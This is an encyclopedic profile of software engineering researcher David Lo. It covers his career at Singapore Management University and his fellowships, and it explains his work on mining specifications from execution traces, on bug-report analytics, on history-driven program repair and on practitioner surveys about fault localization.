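# David Lo: his career and research in software engineering and AI

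## Education, posts and honours

David Lo is a computer scientist at Singapore Management University (SMU) who works on software engineering, particularly on using artificial intelligence to help programmers. Software engineering includes finding out what users need, designing, writing and testing programs, and repairing them after release. Researchers in the field study how people do this work and try to automate parts of it. Lo has spent about twenty years on such automation, mostly with methods that learn from the records software projects produce. He has also surveyed programmers about whether they would use the results.

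Lo (2023) explains in *Research Statement* that his motive is largely cost. Much of the money that organisations spend on software goes into understanding old systems well enough to change them, and Lo cites an estimate by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that bugs cost the American economy 59.5 billion dollars a year. Software projects also store a lot of data about themselves. A version-control system such as Git keeps the code and a history of who changed which file and when, and a tracker such as Bugzilla or Jira keeps the bug reports. Lo wants to turn this data into knowledge that developers can act on, which he calls software analytics.

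Two further terms come from *Trustworthy and Synergistic Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering* (Lo, 2023), a paper on the future of the field in which Lo sets out his programme. A software artifact is any product or by-product of software work that researchers can analyse, such as source code, bug reports, posts on question-and-answer sites and execution traces (ordered records of the events a program produces as it runs). AI for software engineering, or AI4SE, is the use of AI to help build and maintain software, typically by analysing such artifacts. Lo uses "AI" broadly to include machine learning, natural language processing, data mining (the search for recurring patterns in large collections of data), information retrieval (the matching of queries to documents, as in a search engine) and meta-heuristics (general strategies for searching a large space of possible solutions).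 This breadth matters for any account of his career because a definition limited to neural networks would exclude most of his first decade of papers. The earliest deep-learning paper among the selected publications in his research statement dates from 2015.

Before this line of work began, automation in software engineering meant program analysis tools such as linters, which flag suspicious code, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Lo starts his history of AI4SE in the mid-2000s and divides the growth since then into waves. Open-source data became plentiful in the late 2000s. GitHub, which hosts code, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, both opened in 2008. Deep learning reached the field in the 2010s, but several studies found that simpler techniques did as well or better on some tasks. Large language models followed. Google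 introduced BERT in 2018, and Microsoft released CodeBERT, a variant trained on both code and ordinary text, in 2020. Products such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT then brought the technology to working programmers.

### From student to chair professor

Lo earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Nanyang Technological University in 2004 and a doctorate in computer science from the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2008. His doctoral research was on specification mining, the automatic inference of rules for a program's behaviour. An early bepress profile, *david lo*, lists honours including a place on Nanyang's Dean's List in 2004, the NUS President Graduate Fellowship in 2007 and 2008, and second place in a student research competition at a leading programming-languages conference in 2007.

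Singapore Management University (SMU) hired Lo as a lecturer in information systems in May 2008, and he has worked there ever since. He became an assistant professor in January 2009, an associate professor in July 2016 and a full professor in January 2021, according to his curriculum vitae of February 2026, SMU's *David LO*. In April 2021 his title changed from Professor of Information Systems to Professor of Computer Science. He has directed the Information Systems and Technology cluster of SMU's School of Computing and Information Systems since July 2021 and has held the OUB Chair in computer science since July 2023.

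Lo was Singapore Management University's first tenure-track appointment in software engineering, according to its press release *SMU faculty member David Lo is the fourth academic in Singapore* (2024). In the release, the university, which is his employer, describes his part in its later international standing in the field as "instrumental".

His only listed research post elsewhere was a visit to Microsoft Research in the United States from July to September 2014. A survey of Microsoft's programmers about the value of software engineering research appeared the following year. After the survey won a Test of Time award, Lo and Zimmermann (2025) revisited it in a conference talk, *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*.

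### The RISE centre

In April 2020 Lo co-founded the Research Lab for Intelligent Software Engineering (RISE), which combines research in software engineering, AI and cybersecurity. RISE began with nine faculty members and S$4.9 million from 11 projects. By July 2022 it had more than 30 members, including students and research staff, and had won over ten more projects, together worth more than S$10 million. Its members published 73 papers in the academic year 2020 and 126 the following year. By RISE's own count, 27 of the first year's papers and 59 of the second year's appeared in top venues.

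The lab became the Centre for Research on Intelligent Software Engineering in April 2023 and kept its acronym. That July, Singapore Management University reported that the centre had 50 people and ten active projects, with S$16 million in funding. The S$16 million covers only the projects then running, so it is not comparable with the earlier sums. Most of the money came from Singapore's public funders, such as the National Research Foundation, the Ministry of Education and the Cyber Security Agency, and some from industry.

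RISE's two largest research themes are AI for software engineering (AI4SE) and software engineering for AI. The first includes TrustedSEERs, Lo's project on trustworthy AI assistants for software engineers. The second covers how to build, test and certify systems that contain AI. Its main project in 2023 was *The Science of Certified AI Systems*, led by Sun Jun and funded by a grant of about S$9.3 million. Lo was one of the co-investigators. Smaller programmes dealt with emerging technologies, such as drones and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and with the carbon footprint and supply chain of software.

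Lo's leadership of RISE has had a break, though short biographies can suggest otherwise. According to his February 2026 CV, he was director of the lab from April 2020 to March 2021 and deputy director from April 2021 to March 2023. He became director again in April 2023, when the lab became a centre, and held that post until March 2025. He has been co-director since April 2025, and his Singapore Management University staff page, *David LO*, gives the same title. The biography published by EASE (2026), a conference on evaluation in software engineering, for its June meeting still lists him as "Director", but the CV is the better guide because it dates each change to the month.

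### What the fellowships recognise

Lo holds three fellowships from professional bodies. The steering committee of the Automated Software Engineering (ASE) conferences made him a fellow in 2021. According to ASE's *Fellows of Automated Software Engineering*, the committee looks for lasting contributions to its research community and considers service to the conference and journal as well as scientific work. It chose eleven people between 2005 and 2012, then nobody until 2021, when it added Lo and four others.

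The other two come from much larger organisations. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) reserves its fellow grade for members whose work has advanced engineering, science or technology in an important way. IEEE Computer Society (2021) announced Lo's elevation on 3 December 2021, in the class of 2022, for which the IEEE's board chose 311 members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) names each class for the year before the announcement, so ACM (2024) published Lo's class, that of 2023, on 24 January 2024. Its 68 members included Tim Berners-Lee and the deep-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. ACM describes its fellows as one per cent of its membership, chosen by their peers for contributions to computing.

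Lo's CV lists his ACM fellowship under 2024, but *2023 OCAA Winners*, an alumni awards page from his old department, the NUS School of Computing, lists it under 2023. The dates differ because the 2023 class of fellows was announced in 2024.

The IEEE honoured Lo with a citation for "synergizing software engineering and data mining". About two years later, ACM's citation honoured him for "synergizing artificial intelligence and software engineering". ACM named the purposes as software analytics and human-in-the-loop automation, in which a person continues to check or steer what the tool does.

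There is little evidence that Lo moved from data mining to AI between 2021 and 2024. He counts data mining as a kind of AI, so both citations can cover the same papers. In December 2023, a month before the ACM announcement, he still arranged his research topics on a line from software engineering to data mining, and he listed large language models among his further interests. Singapore Management University's news item on the IEEE fellowship placed him between software engineering and "data science". The speaker's page for a conference on mining software repositories, MSR's *David Lo* (2025), describes him as "championing" AI4SE since the mid-2000s. The AI label now includes work that Lo and his co-authors first published as pattern mining.

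### Collaborators and students

Lo wrote almost all of his papers with others, and his co-authors vary by topic. Siau-Cheng Khoo of NUS co-wrote every conference paper that Lo's CV lists for 2006 and 2007. In 2007, Chao Liu worked with them on rules about the order of events in a program, and Shahar Maoz worked with them on models of how a program's parts interact. Khoo and Lo kept working together after Lo's doctorate and shared a grant at NUS in 2014.

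At SMU, Lo gained more collaborators, at first in data mining. He worked with Jiawei Han and Hong Cheng on algorithms that find informative patterns in sequences, and with Ee-Peng Lim on patterns in social networks, including networks of developers. Two partnerships that began in 2010 lasted much longer. Julia Lawall wrote with him about bugs and patches in large systems such as the Linux kernel. Lingxiao Jiang, a colleague at SMU, worked with him on tracing failures to faulty code, shared many of his later grants and became a co-director of RISE.

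Visitors also became long-term collaborators. Xin Xia visited from Zhejiang University between 2012 and 2014 and was still publishing with Lo in 2024, after posts at Monash University and Huawei. Tegawendé Bissyandé visited from Bordeaux in 2012 and co-wrote a paper with him in 2025. From 2016, Claire Le Goues worked with Lo and his student Xuan-Bach Le on automated program repair, in which a tool generates bug fixes. The first author on the recent papers about language models for code is often a younger member of the group, such as Zhou Yang, Xin Zhou or Junda He.

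Lo's research group at SMU is SOAR, short for Software Analytics Research. Its list of former doctoral students has 14 names, one of them co-supervised. Their thesis subjects follow his interests closely:

| Former student | Thesis | Subject | Employer listed by SOAR, about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucia | 2014 | Ranking the likely locations of a bug | Schroder Investment Management |
| Shaowei Wang | 2015 | Searching code | Mississippi State University |
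| Yuan Tian | 2017 | Managing bug reports and patches | Queen's University, Canada |
| Pavneet Singh Kochhar | 2017 | How testing and debugging work in practice | Microsoft, Canada |
| Tien-Duy B. Le | 2017 | Locating bugs and inferring specifications | Hudson River Trading |
| Xuan-Bach Le | 2018 | Automatic repairs that fit the tests too narrowly | University of Melbourne |
| Ferdian Thung | 2018 | Recommending library functions to programmers | SMU |
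| Thong Hoang | 2020 | Statistical and deep-learning models of software data | CSIRO, Australia |

Among the others, Bowen Xu went to North Carolina State University, and Hong Jin Kang took a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### Service and recognition

Lo was programme co-chair of two leading software engineering conferences, the ACM conference on the Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE) in 2024 and the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2025. He held the same post at ASE in 2020. Programme chairs run the selection of papers, which gives them influence over the field because computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. In 2024 Lo was also a founding general co-chair of FORGE, a conference on large AI models and software engineering.

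He served on the executive committee of SIGSOFT, ACM's special interest group for software engineering, from 2021 to 2024, according to ACM's *SIGSOFT*, and chaired the group's awards over the same years. His CV lists him on the committee again until 2027, as treasurer and secretary. The IEEE's technical council for software engineering gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2021. Singapore Management University described him as the first recipient in Singapore and the second in Asia.

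The most recent count of Lo's honours, published by EASE, is over 20 awards, including four Test-of-Time awards for older papers and seventeen Distinguished Paper awards from SIGSOFT and the IEEE council. The MSR conference gave him its Foundational Contribution Award in 2025. In March 2026, SANER, a conference on software analysis and maintenance, gave Lo and six co-authors a Distinguished Paper award for a study of how developers misuse trusted execution environments, the protected areas that some processors set aside for sensitive code.

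Other researchers had cited his work more than 48,000 times by June 2026, up from about 31,000 in January 2024 and 18,000 in December 2021. The total is high partly because he has published so many papers. Singapore Management University already counted over 500 at the start of 2024.

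## Inferring a program's rules from its runs

A specification states what a program must and must not do. For a library that handles files, it might include the rule that a program must open a file before reading it and close it afterwards. Many projects have no specification, or only an outdated one, because deadlines leave little time for writing and programmers often change the code without updating the documentation. In his doctoral research on specification mining, which Siau-Cheng Khoo supervised, Lo tried to recover the missing rules automatically.

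Programmers need specifications to understand old code. In *Mining Patterns and Rules for Software Specification Discovery*, Lo and Khoo (2008) put the cost of understanding such code at about 45% of all spending on software. This figure is rough because it is the product of two published estimates, one from 1984 and one from 2000. Verification tools need specifications too. A model checker, for example, checks every path through a model of a program against a rule that somebody has to supply.

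Lo inferred a program's rules from execution traces, which record the events in a run. These events are usually calls to methods, the named blocks of code that make up a program. To collect traces, Lo added instructions that log each call and then ran the program's tests. One run might yield ⟨open, read, read, close⟩. In *Mining Specifications in Diversified Formats from Execution Traces*, Lo (2008) proposed mining specifications in several formats from such traces. People could read these specifications to understand a program or feed them to model checkers to find bugs.

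### SMArTIC: filter, cluster, learn, merge

One such format is the finite-state automaton, a set of states joined by arrows labelled with events. An automaton accepts a trace if its events follow the arrows from the start state to an end state. Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodik and James Larus had shown in 2002 how to learn an automaton from traces. Their learner took in all the traces, including erroneous ones, and a later step called coring removed rarely used arrows.

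In *SMArTIC*, Lo and Khoo (2006) changed the order of work based on two hypotheses. They expected that removing erroneous traces before learning would produce a more accurate automaton, because pruning afterwards can cut correct arrows or break the automaton apart. They also expected better results from learning on separate groups of related traces and merging the results. A learner given unrelated traces together tends to over-generalise, producing an automaton that accepts mixtures of behaviour that the program should never show.

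SMArTIC therefore starts by filtering the traces. It looks for rules of the form pre → post, meaning that whenever the events "pre" occur, the events "post" eventually follow. A rule's support is the number of points in the traces where "pre" occurs and "post" eventually follows. Its confidence is that number divided by the number of points where "pre" occurs. If "lock" occurs at 100 points and "unlock" eventually follows at 98 of them, the rule "lock, then eventually unlock" has a support of 98 and a confidence of 98%. SMArTIC would treat the two exceptions as likely errors and discard the traces that contain them. Only rules with high confidence below 100% are useful for filtering, since no trace breaks a rule with 100% confidence.

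SMArTIC groups the remaining traces into clusters by similarity. It compares them using sequence alignment, a technique from DNA analysis that inserts gaps into two strings to find their best match. Loops would distort the comparison, so SMArTIC first collapses repetitions. The trace ABCBCDABCBCBCD becomes (A(BC)+D)+, where the plus sign means "one or more times". In this form, the trace closely resembles ABCD, which the same code might produce in a shorter run.

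A learner called sk-strings, which Ammons and colleagues had also used, then builds one automaton per cluster. It arranges the traces as a tree and merges states that have the same likely continuations, so the automaton can accept sequences that no run produced. It also assigns each arrow a probability. SMArTIC then merges the clusters' automata into one that accepts exactly the traces that at least one of them accepts.

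Lo and Khoo scored the mined automaton by comparing it with a known correct one. Precision is the proportion of traces generated from the mined automaton that the correct one accepts, so low precision means that the mined automaton allows illegal behaviour. Recall is the proportion of traces generated from the correct automaton that the mined one accepts, so low recall means that the mined automaton forbids legal behaviour. They also measured co-emission, which compares the probabilities that the two automata give to the same traces.

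The main experiment used Jakarta Commons Net, an open-source Java library for network protocols. Lo and Khoo built a simple version-control program on its file-transfer functions and drew an automaton of the program's correct behaviour. They generated traces from this automaton, made 10% of them erroneous and ran several miners on them. They repeated the experiment 100 times, with these results:

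| Miner | Precision | Recall | Co-emission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArTIC | 0.484 | 0.981 | 0.653 |
| SMArTIC without filtering | 0.426 | 1.000 | 0.616 |
| SMArTIC without clustering | 0.263 | 0.984 | 0.532 |
| sk-strings with coring | 0.289 | 0.581 | 0.447 |
| sk-strings alone | 0.225 | 1.000 | 0.533 |

The results support both hypotheses. SMArTIC more than doubled the precision of the plain learner with almost no loss of recall, whereas coring cut recall by over 40%. Clustering contributed most of the gain. Still, more than half of the traces that SMArTIC's automaton generated were illegal. The filter removed 43% of the erroneous traces and only 4% of the valid ones, but valid traces were nine times as common, so from a batch of 1,000 it would have discarded about 43 erroneous traces and 36 valid ones.

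Lo and Khoo also ran almost 2,000 simulations. On a small model of the X11 windowing library, with errors in 10% of the traces, filtering kept precision above 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the plain learner. On random models with 10 states, clustering raised precision from 0.437 to 0.584. Precision was much lower on larger models. With 30 states, clustering raised it more than a hundredfold, but only from 0.0004 to 0.059, and with 40 states SMArTIC's precision was 0.014.

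### Patterns and rules of any length

A large automaton is also hard to read, so Lo looked for smaller pieces of specification. *Efficient Mining of Iterative Patterns for Software Specification Discovery* (Lo, Khoo and Liu, 2007) introduced the iterative pattern, a series of events that recurs often, both within a trace and across traces. Only events that are not in the pattern may occur between one of its events and the next. The paper's example is a simplified telephone-switching protocol: off hook, dial tone on, dial tone off, seizure of a line, ring tone, answer, connection on. A trace in which the ring tone returns after the answer does not match, because the events are out of order. A trace with three answers in a row does not match either, because the pattern contains only one.

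Data miners already had two related techniques. Sequential pattern mining counts the sequences that contain a pattern and ignores repeats within a sequence, such as those produced by loops. In the sequences DBABABCE and DBABBBAB, the iterative pattern ⟨A, B⟩ has four instances, but a sequential miner would count two. Episode mining counts repeats, but only of events that fall within a window of fixed size. Lo's methods use no window. A program may do any amount of work between acquiring a lock and releasing it, so a fixed window would miss some of these pairs.

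A recurrent rule, which Lo also called a temporal rule, adds the condition that whenever one series of events has occurred, another eventually follows. In *Mining temporal rules for software maintenance*, Lo, Khoo and Liu (2008) wrote such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation that model checkers can read. "Whenever lock, eventually unlock" becomes G(lock → XF unlock), where G means "at every point", X "from the next event" and F "eventually". For these rules, support is the number of traces that contain the first series, and confidence has the same meaning as in SMArTIC. Earlier miners of such rules could handle only two events at a time. In *Mining Past-Time Temporal Rules*, Lo, Khoo and Liu (2008) extended the work to rules about what must have happened earlier.

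Without a window or a limit on length, the number of candidates grows very quickly. Lo and his co-authors limited it partly by using a property that many pattern miners rely on. If a pattern is too rare, every extension of it is also too rare, so the search can skip those extensions. They also dropped redundant results. For example, the rule that inserting a card in a cash machine leads to a PIN entry is redundant if a longer rule, which adds a goodbye message and the return of the card, has the same support and confidence.

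On synthetic data, dropping redundant results early made pattern mining up to 92 times faster and reduced the number of patterns by a factor of up to 1,250. For rules, it reduced the output by a factor of up to 8,500. The workshop paper that summarised Lo's doctorate reports that rule mining was up to 147 times faster, while the journal article reports 28 times. Both papers compare Lo's algorithm with a version that keeps redundant results.

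### Tests on JBoss and on planted bugs

Lo and colleagues mined patterns from runs of JBoss Application Server, a widely used platform for Java business applications that had over 100,000 lines of code and comments. Tests of its transaction manager produced 28 traces with 2,551 events in total. Mining them took 29 seconds and left 44 patterns after post-processing. Without pruning, the mining had not finished after eight hours and had produced more than 5 gigabytes of patterns. The longest pattern, with 32 events, ran from connecting to the server to committing a transaction and disposing of it. The most frequent was lock followed by unlock.

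Rule mining on the same component gave 182 rules, many of which differed only slightly from one another. It gave only six rules for the security component. One of these six describes how JBoss authenticates a user, and Lo and colleagues checked its meaning against the JBoss documentation.

They also tested whether mined rules could find bugs. They reasoned that if a program behaves one way 99% of the time and the opposite way 1% of the time, the 1% is probably a bug. They planted four bugs in a version-control application like the one in the SMArTIC study and mined five rules from 36 traces. One rule was that a program that renames the old version of a file must later store the new one. A model checker found violations of two of the rules, which exposed three of the four bugs.

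No two-event rule could have found these bugs, because the same call has different consequences in different scenarios. For instance, deleting a file requires a log entry in one scenario but not in another. The miner missed the fourth bug because it could not express a rule with "not" and "until". The researchers chose the bugs and drew the model by hand, so the study does not show how often mined rules would find bugs in ordinary software.

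### Frequent behaviour and required behaviour

All of these methods depend on the tests that produce the traces. If no test makes a file transfer fail, the traces won't show how the program handles that failure. Lo and colleagues acknowledged that the output "can only be as good as the input". They called their rule miner "statistically" sound and complete, meaning that it finds every non-redundant rule that meets the chosen thresholds in the given traces, and no others.

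Static analysis, which examines code without running it, offers a way around this limit. *Mining Software Specifications* (2011), a book Lo edited with Khoo, Chao Liu and Jiawei Han, brought together work on traces, on static analysis and on combinations of the two. Routledge lists a chapter by Suresh Thummalapenta, Tao Xie and Madhuri Marri on mining rules from source code on the web. The editors wanted such techniques to become a standard part of the software programmers use to write code.

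More data would not settle whether a frequent pattern is required. Le, Le and colleagues give an example in *Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions* (2015) from Java's StringTokenizer, which splits text into tokens. One miner, CONTRACTOR++, inferred that a program must continue until no tokens remain, but a programmer may stop at any time. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) traces the problem to association-rule learning, the branch of data mining where the measures of support and confidence originated. Critics objected early on that relying on these measures can confuse co-occurrence with implication.

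Bodik's project page, *Specification Mining*, states that "specification mining is not data mining", because they learn different properties and need different algorithms. His group treated the task as learning a formal language, with each trace as a sentence. Lo and Khoo, in *Software Specification Discovery* (2007), presented specification mining as "a new data mining approach".

Bodik's miner could learn that a program may read from a network connection only after accepting it from another connection already prepared for listening. This rule specifies which object each call concerns. Lo's temporal rules reduce each method to a symbol, so "lock, then unlock" does not show whether the program released the same lock it had acquired.

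Bodik's and Lo's methods still both rely on frequency. Bodik's maxim was "Common behavior is correct behavior", and SMArTIC contains the same learner that Bodik's group had used. Frequency alone cannot show that a rule is obligatory, so both methods leave some judgement to people. In Bodik's method, an expert examines and refines the automata before anyone uses them to find bugs. In Lo's framework for temporal rules, a user selects which rules go to the model checker.

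In 2015, when automata were still hard to infer accurately, Lo and three co-authors built SpecForge. It runs seven existing miners on the same traces and breaks each resulting automaton into simple rules about two events, such as "a is always followed by b" or "a is never immediately followed by b". By default it keeps only the rules that hold in all seven automata and combines them into a new automaton. The researchers tested it on 13 library classes, with traces from ten programs.

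SpecForge averaged 90.57% precision and 54.58% recall, so most of what its automata allowed was correct, but they rejected almost half of the legal behaviour. Its F-measure, which balances precision and recall, averaged 64.21%, against 56.45% for the best single miner. Le and colleagues had removed steps that no test exercised from the correct automata before scoring, so those steps do not explain the low recall, though the traces may still have lacked some combinations of steps. The errors came mainly from wrong rules that SpecForge kept. Removing four of them from the model of one class, Hashtable, would have raised its F-measure from 61.22% to 72.30%. Using only three of SpecForge's six kinds of rule raised its average recall to 71.82% and lowered its precision to 83.35%, but Le and colleagues found that setting by trying alternatives on the same 13 classes.

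### Specifications from language models

Language models can write specifications from a description of what a program should do. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested how well they write preconditions (what must hold before a program runs) and postconditions (what must hold after). The models did better on preconditions, and none got every task right. This approach also needs a clear description of the program. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep mining traces, since engineers often have plenty of logs but little documentation.

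The method in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) is closer to Lo's. It runs a program's tests and records the program's state before and after each call. A language model then writes a specification from the test code and these records, which the method checks against the observed behaviour and, within limits, against the code. *Path2Spec* (2026) depends less on tests. It extracts the possible paths through the code and prompts a language model to write a specification for each. A verifier checks the model's output and returns any errors to the model for correction. Both methods check specifications against the existing code, so a specification that describes a bug can pass. Lo's reliance on frequency gave some protection against this, as long as the bug appeared in only a few traces.

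Researchers now also mine automata from the behaviour of AI agents. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that builds small finite-state machines from records of what language-model agents did. The machines take milliseconds to build and can predict an agent's next step or flag a run that is likely to fail, so that a monitor can stop it early.

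## Learning from bug reports, past fixes and programmers

Lo's specification miners needed traces from new runs of a program, but he also mined the records that software projects already keep, such as bug reports, old versions of the code and discussions between programmers. Mining software repositories (MSR) is the study of this stored data to learn how people develop software or to automate part of their work. The field's main conference, also called MSR, began as a workshop in 2004.

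At that time most such records were inside companies. GitHub and Stack Overflow made far more of them public, and Lo recounts that by 2013 researchers had analysed version histories and bug trackers from tens of thousands of GitHub projects. In a profile for SMU's research office, Lo told El-Awady that he wanted to analyse software data at the scale of the whole internet, and so reuse what thousands of developers had learned over many years.

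Much of this work concerned bug reports. Lo and his co-authors built tools that find duplicate reports, rank reports by priority, suggest a developer to handle each one and point to the files likely to contain the bug. *The (Software) Bug Doctor* (Chan, 2019) describes DIVER, a tool that Lo built with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company Tencent. DIVER monitors feedback from users of Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, for signs of new faults. In January 2018 it helped developers identify 18 faults, and in tests it outperformed an earlier tool by 29.4% in precision and 32.5% in recall.

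In a 2025 conference talk, *Charting New Gold Mines*, Lo divided such research into mining for insight and mining for automation. Mining for insight uses an archive to learn about software, such as what kinds of bug occur, while mining for automation uses an archive to build a tool. Lo's example of insight was a 2012 study of bugs in machine learning systems, and his example of automation was a 2016 program repair method.

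### Bugs in machine learning systems

By 2012, researchers had studied bugs in many kinds of software, but not in machine learning systems as a group. In *An empirical study of bugs in machine learning systems* (2012), Thung, Wang and colleagues, including Lo, examined three Apache projects: Mahout (data mining), Lucene (information retrieval) and OpenNLP (natural language processing). They read the bug reports and their fixes and sorted the bugs into categories.

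Faults in an algorithm or method were the largest category, with 22.6% of the bugs. Another 15.6% were non-functional, affecting qualities such as performance, and 13% came from giving a variable the wrong value or no initial value. The team also compared the categories by severity and by the time and effort needed to fix the bugs. The results mattered to software engineering researchers too, because many used machine learning toolkits in their own studies.

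All three systems are older than today's deep learning frameworks, so the percentages may not hold for current AI software. By 2019 Lo was studying bugs in two of those frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, whose faults can affect every system built on them. In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023), Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues found that machine learning bugs take more effort to fix than other bugs.

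The earliest deep-learning paper in Lo's research statement is *Deep Learning for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2015), which he wrote with Xinli Yang and three others. Defect prediction estimates which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. The just-in-time version assesses each change when a programmer submits it, while the programmer still remembers the details. Lo regards defect prediction as one of the first uses of deep learning in software engineering. Such a tool only labels a change as risky or safe, which is a modest output by later standards.

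### Choosing repairs by precedent

Automated program repair tools write bug fixes. The best-known of the early 2010s produced many candidate patches and ran the project's tests on each. GenProg made random edits, favoured the candidates that passed more tests and edited them further. PAR worked similarly but used templates that its developers had derived by hand from programmers' patches. The search could take more than ten hours, and a patch that passed every test could still be wrong, because tests check only part of a program's behaviour.

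For example, a bug in Commons Math, a Java library, raised an error when the product of two numbers was zero or more, instead of only when it was greater than zero. GenProg made the tests pass by deleting the line that raised the error, so the program no longer reported the error at all. The library's developers had fixed the bug by changing ">=" to ">".

Programmers seldom fix a bug by deleting such a line. In *History Driven Program Repair* (2016), Xuan-Bach Le, Lo and Le Goues used evidence of how programmers had fixed past bugs to choose among candidate patches.

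They first collected past fixes from large, popular Java projects on GitHub. They kept a change only if its description contained a word such as "fix", it included at least one test and it altered no more than two lines of code. The size limit excluded changes that mixed a repair with new features. This left 3,000 fixes from more than 700 projects.

Their software then compared the code before and after each fix and stored the difference as a small graph, which recorded the kind of edit and the kind of code it affected but not the names of variables. If one programmer replaced x1 with x2 in a method call and another replaced y1 with y2 in a different call, the software treated both fixes as the same pattern. It kept every pattern that occurred at least twice, along with its frequency.

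To repair a new bug, the tool starts with the failing tests and a list of suspicious lines. It picks ten of these lines and makes a random edit to each, choosing from twelve kinds of edit, such as replacing a statement or changing an operator. It then adds one of the ten edits to the patch. Edits that resemble common past fixes have a better chance of selection. If a patch contains N edits with frequencies f₁ to f_N, its score is their average:

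score = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Averaging prevents one unusual but harmless edit from ruling out a good patch. The tool works on 40 candidates at a time. It runs the failing tests on each, saves the patches that pass and edits the others again. It stops after ten solutions, ten rounds or 90 minutes, and gives the programmer a ranked list to check.

Le and colleagues tested the tool on Defects4J, a public collection of 357 real bugs from five Java projects. They excluded bugs that seemed too hard for the tools of the time, such as those whose fixes changed more than six lines, which left 90. The tool correctly fixed 23 of these, compared with four for PAR and one for GenProg. A correct fix had to pass all the tests and behave like the developers' own fix, which Le judged by hand. The 23 fixes took an average of 20 minutes each.

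The test conditions were hard on the older tools. Each tool had one 90-minute attempt per bug, whereas earlier experiments had given GenProg and PAR ten attempts of up to 12 hours. PAR's code was not public, so the team wrote its own version. The team also supplied the tool with the faulty method for each bug. The 23 bugs make up only about 6% of the full Defects4J collection.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the past fixes, because Le and colleagues did not report a run of their tool without them. Some of the gain came from the choice of edits. PAR could not fix one of the bugs, for example, because it had no way to replace a return statement. The history did not improve the final ranking either. The correct patch came first for 11 of the 23 bugs when the tool ranked patches by historical frequency, but for 13 when it listed them in the order it had found them.

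Other researchers extended the idea in *Shaping Program Repair Space with Existing Patches and Similar Code* (2018). Their tool, SimFix, combined past patches with similar code from elsewhere and fixed 34 Defects4J bugs. Just, Parnin and colleagues found in *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (2018) that tests written by a project's developers make repair tools look better than they are. With tests from users, the tools produced fewer correct patches and took longer. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because in 2026 coding agents built on language models fix bugs as part of larger jobs, some of which would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

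### What Microsoft's programmers valued

Lo also asked programmers whether they wanted such tools. In 2015, the year after his visit to Microsoft Research, Lo, Zimmermann and Nachiappan Nagappan published a survey of Microsoft staff. Lo wrote short summaries of 571 papers from leading software engineering conferences held between 2009 and 2014. The researchers invited 3,000 randomly chosen technical employees to rate 40 summaries each, and 512 took part. Participants could rate an idea as essential, worthwhile, unimportant or unwise, or say that they did not understand it.

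Of the ratings from people who understood the idea, 71% were positive, including 20% that were "essential". Experienced staff were more critical: 64% of ratings from the most experienced quarter were positive and 14% were "essential", compared with 75% and 23% from the least experienced quarter. Managers were also more critical than the people they managed, and testers were the most positive job group. The survey does not show why experience made a difference. Experienced staff may know better which problems matter, or may be more attached to their existing methods.

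For papers from two of the conferences, citations had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of "essential" ratings. The researchers also listed the five papers whose citations most exceeded their appeal to practitioners. Three dealt with archives of bug data: one tested whether records of bug fixes are representative, one predicted defects in a project from another project's data, and one used the history of bug reports to assign new ones. Five papers are too few to judge a field by, but these are close to Lo's own subjects. Practitioners preferred work such as a tool that finds memory leaks and shows where to fix them.

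Only 3.4% of the votes were "unwise", and the survey asked participants to explain those votes. Some saw no need for the tool or thought it would cost more than it saved. Others doubted it would work on large systems. Two objections apply directly to Lo's work. One participant thought it unwise to rely on descriptions because people often fill them in incorrectly, which is a problem for any tool that learns from bug reports. Another feared that automated repair would make developers careless about introducing bugs.

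The survey measured first impressions of short summaries at one company. It did not cover whether anyone would adopt the ideas, because adoption also depends on habits and on whether a usable tool exists. *How practitioners perceive the relevance of ESEM research* (Carver, Dieste and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up that Lo co-wrote, surveyed practitioners about papers from another conference and found that they generally considered the papers relevant to industry.

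### How accurate must fault localization be?

Fault localization means ranking the places in a program by how likely each is to contain the bug. The most studied methods compare the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. Tarantula, published in 2002, gives each line a suspiciousness score:

suspiciousness = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Here F and P are the numbers of failing and passing tests, and f and p are the numbers of each that run the line. Suppose a program fails two tests and passes ten. A line that runs in both failing tests and one passing test scores 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A line that runs in all twelve tests scores 0.5. Other methods search the code for places that match the text of a bug report. Lo and colleagues at SMU combined test results with bug report text in a tool called AML, which they presented in 2015.

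In *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016) asked 386 practitioners from more than 30 countries how good a fault localization tool would have to be. To satisfy 90% of them, a tool would have to put the fault among its first five suggestions at least 90% of the time.

In a project with 100 bugs, the tool could therefore rank the fault outside the top five for no more than ten. Consistency matters more than a perfect ranking on some of the bugs. A tool that ranked the fault fifth for 90 bugs would qualify even if it missed the other ten completely, but one that ranked it first for 80 and twentieth for the other 20 would not. These are stated intentions, however, and people may behave differently once they have a tool.

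Experiments on actual debugging had given researchers reason to doubt that such tools helped programmers. Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso compared students who used Tarantula with students who did not, and found no strong evidence that the tool made debugging faster. The two bugs they used were in small programs, a version of Tetris and a text-processing library called NanoXML, which had 6,811 lines of code in total. A later study by Xie and colleagues, also with students, suggested that such tools could make programmers slightly worse at finding faults.

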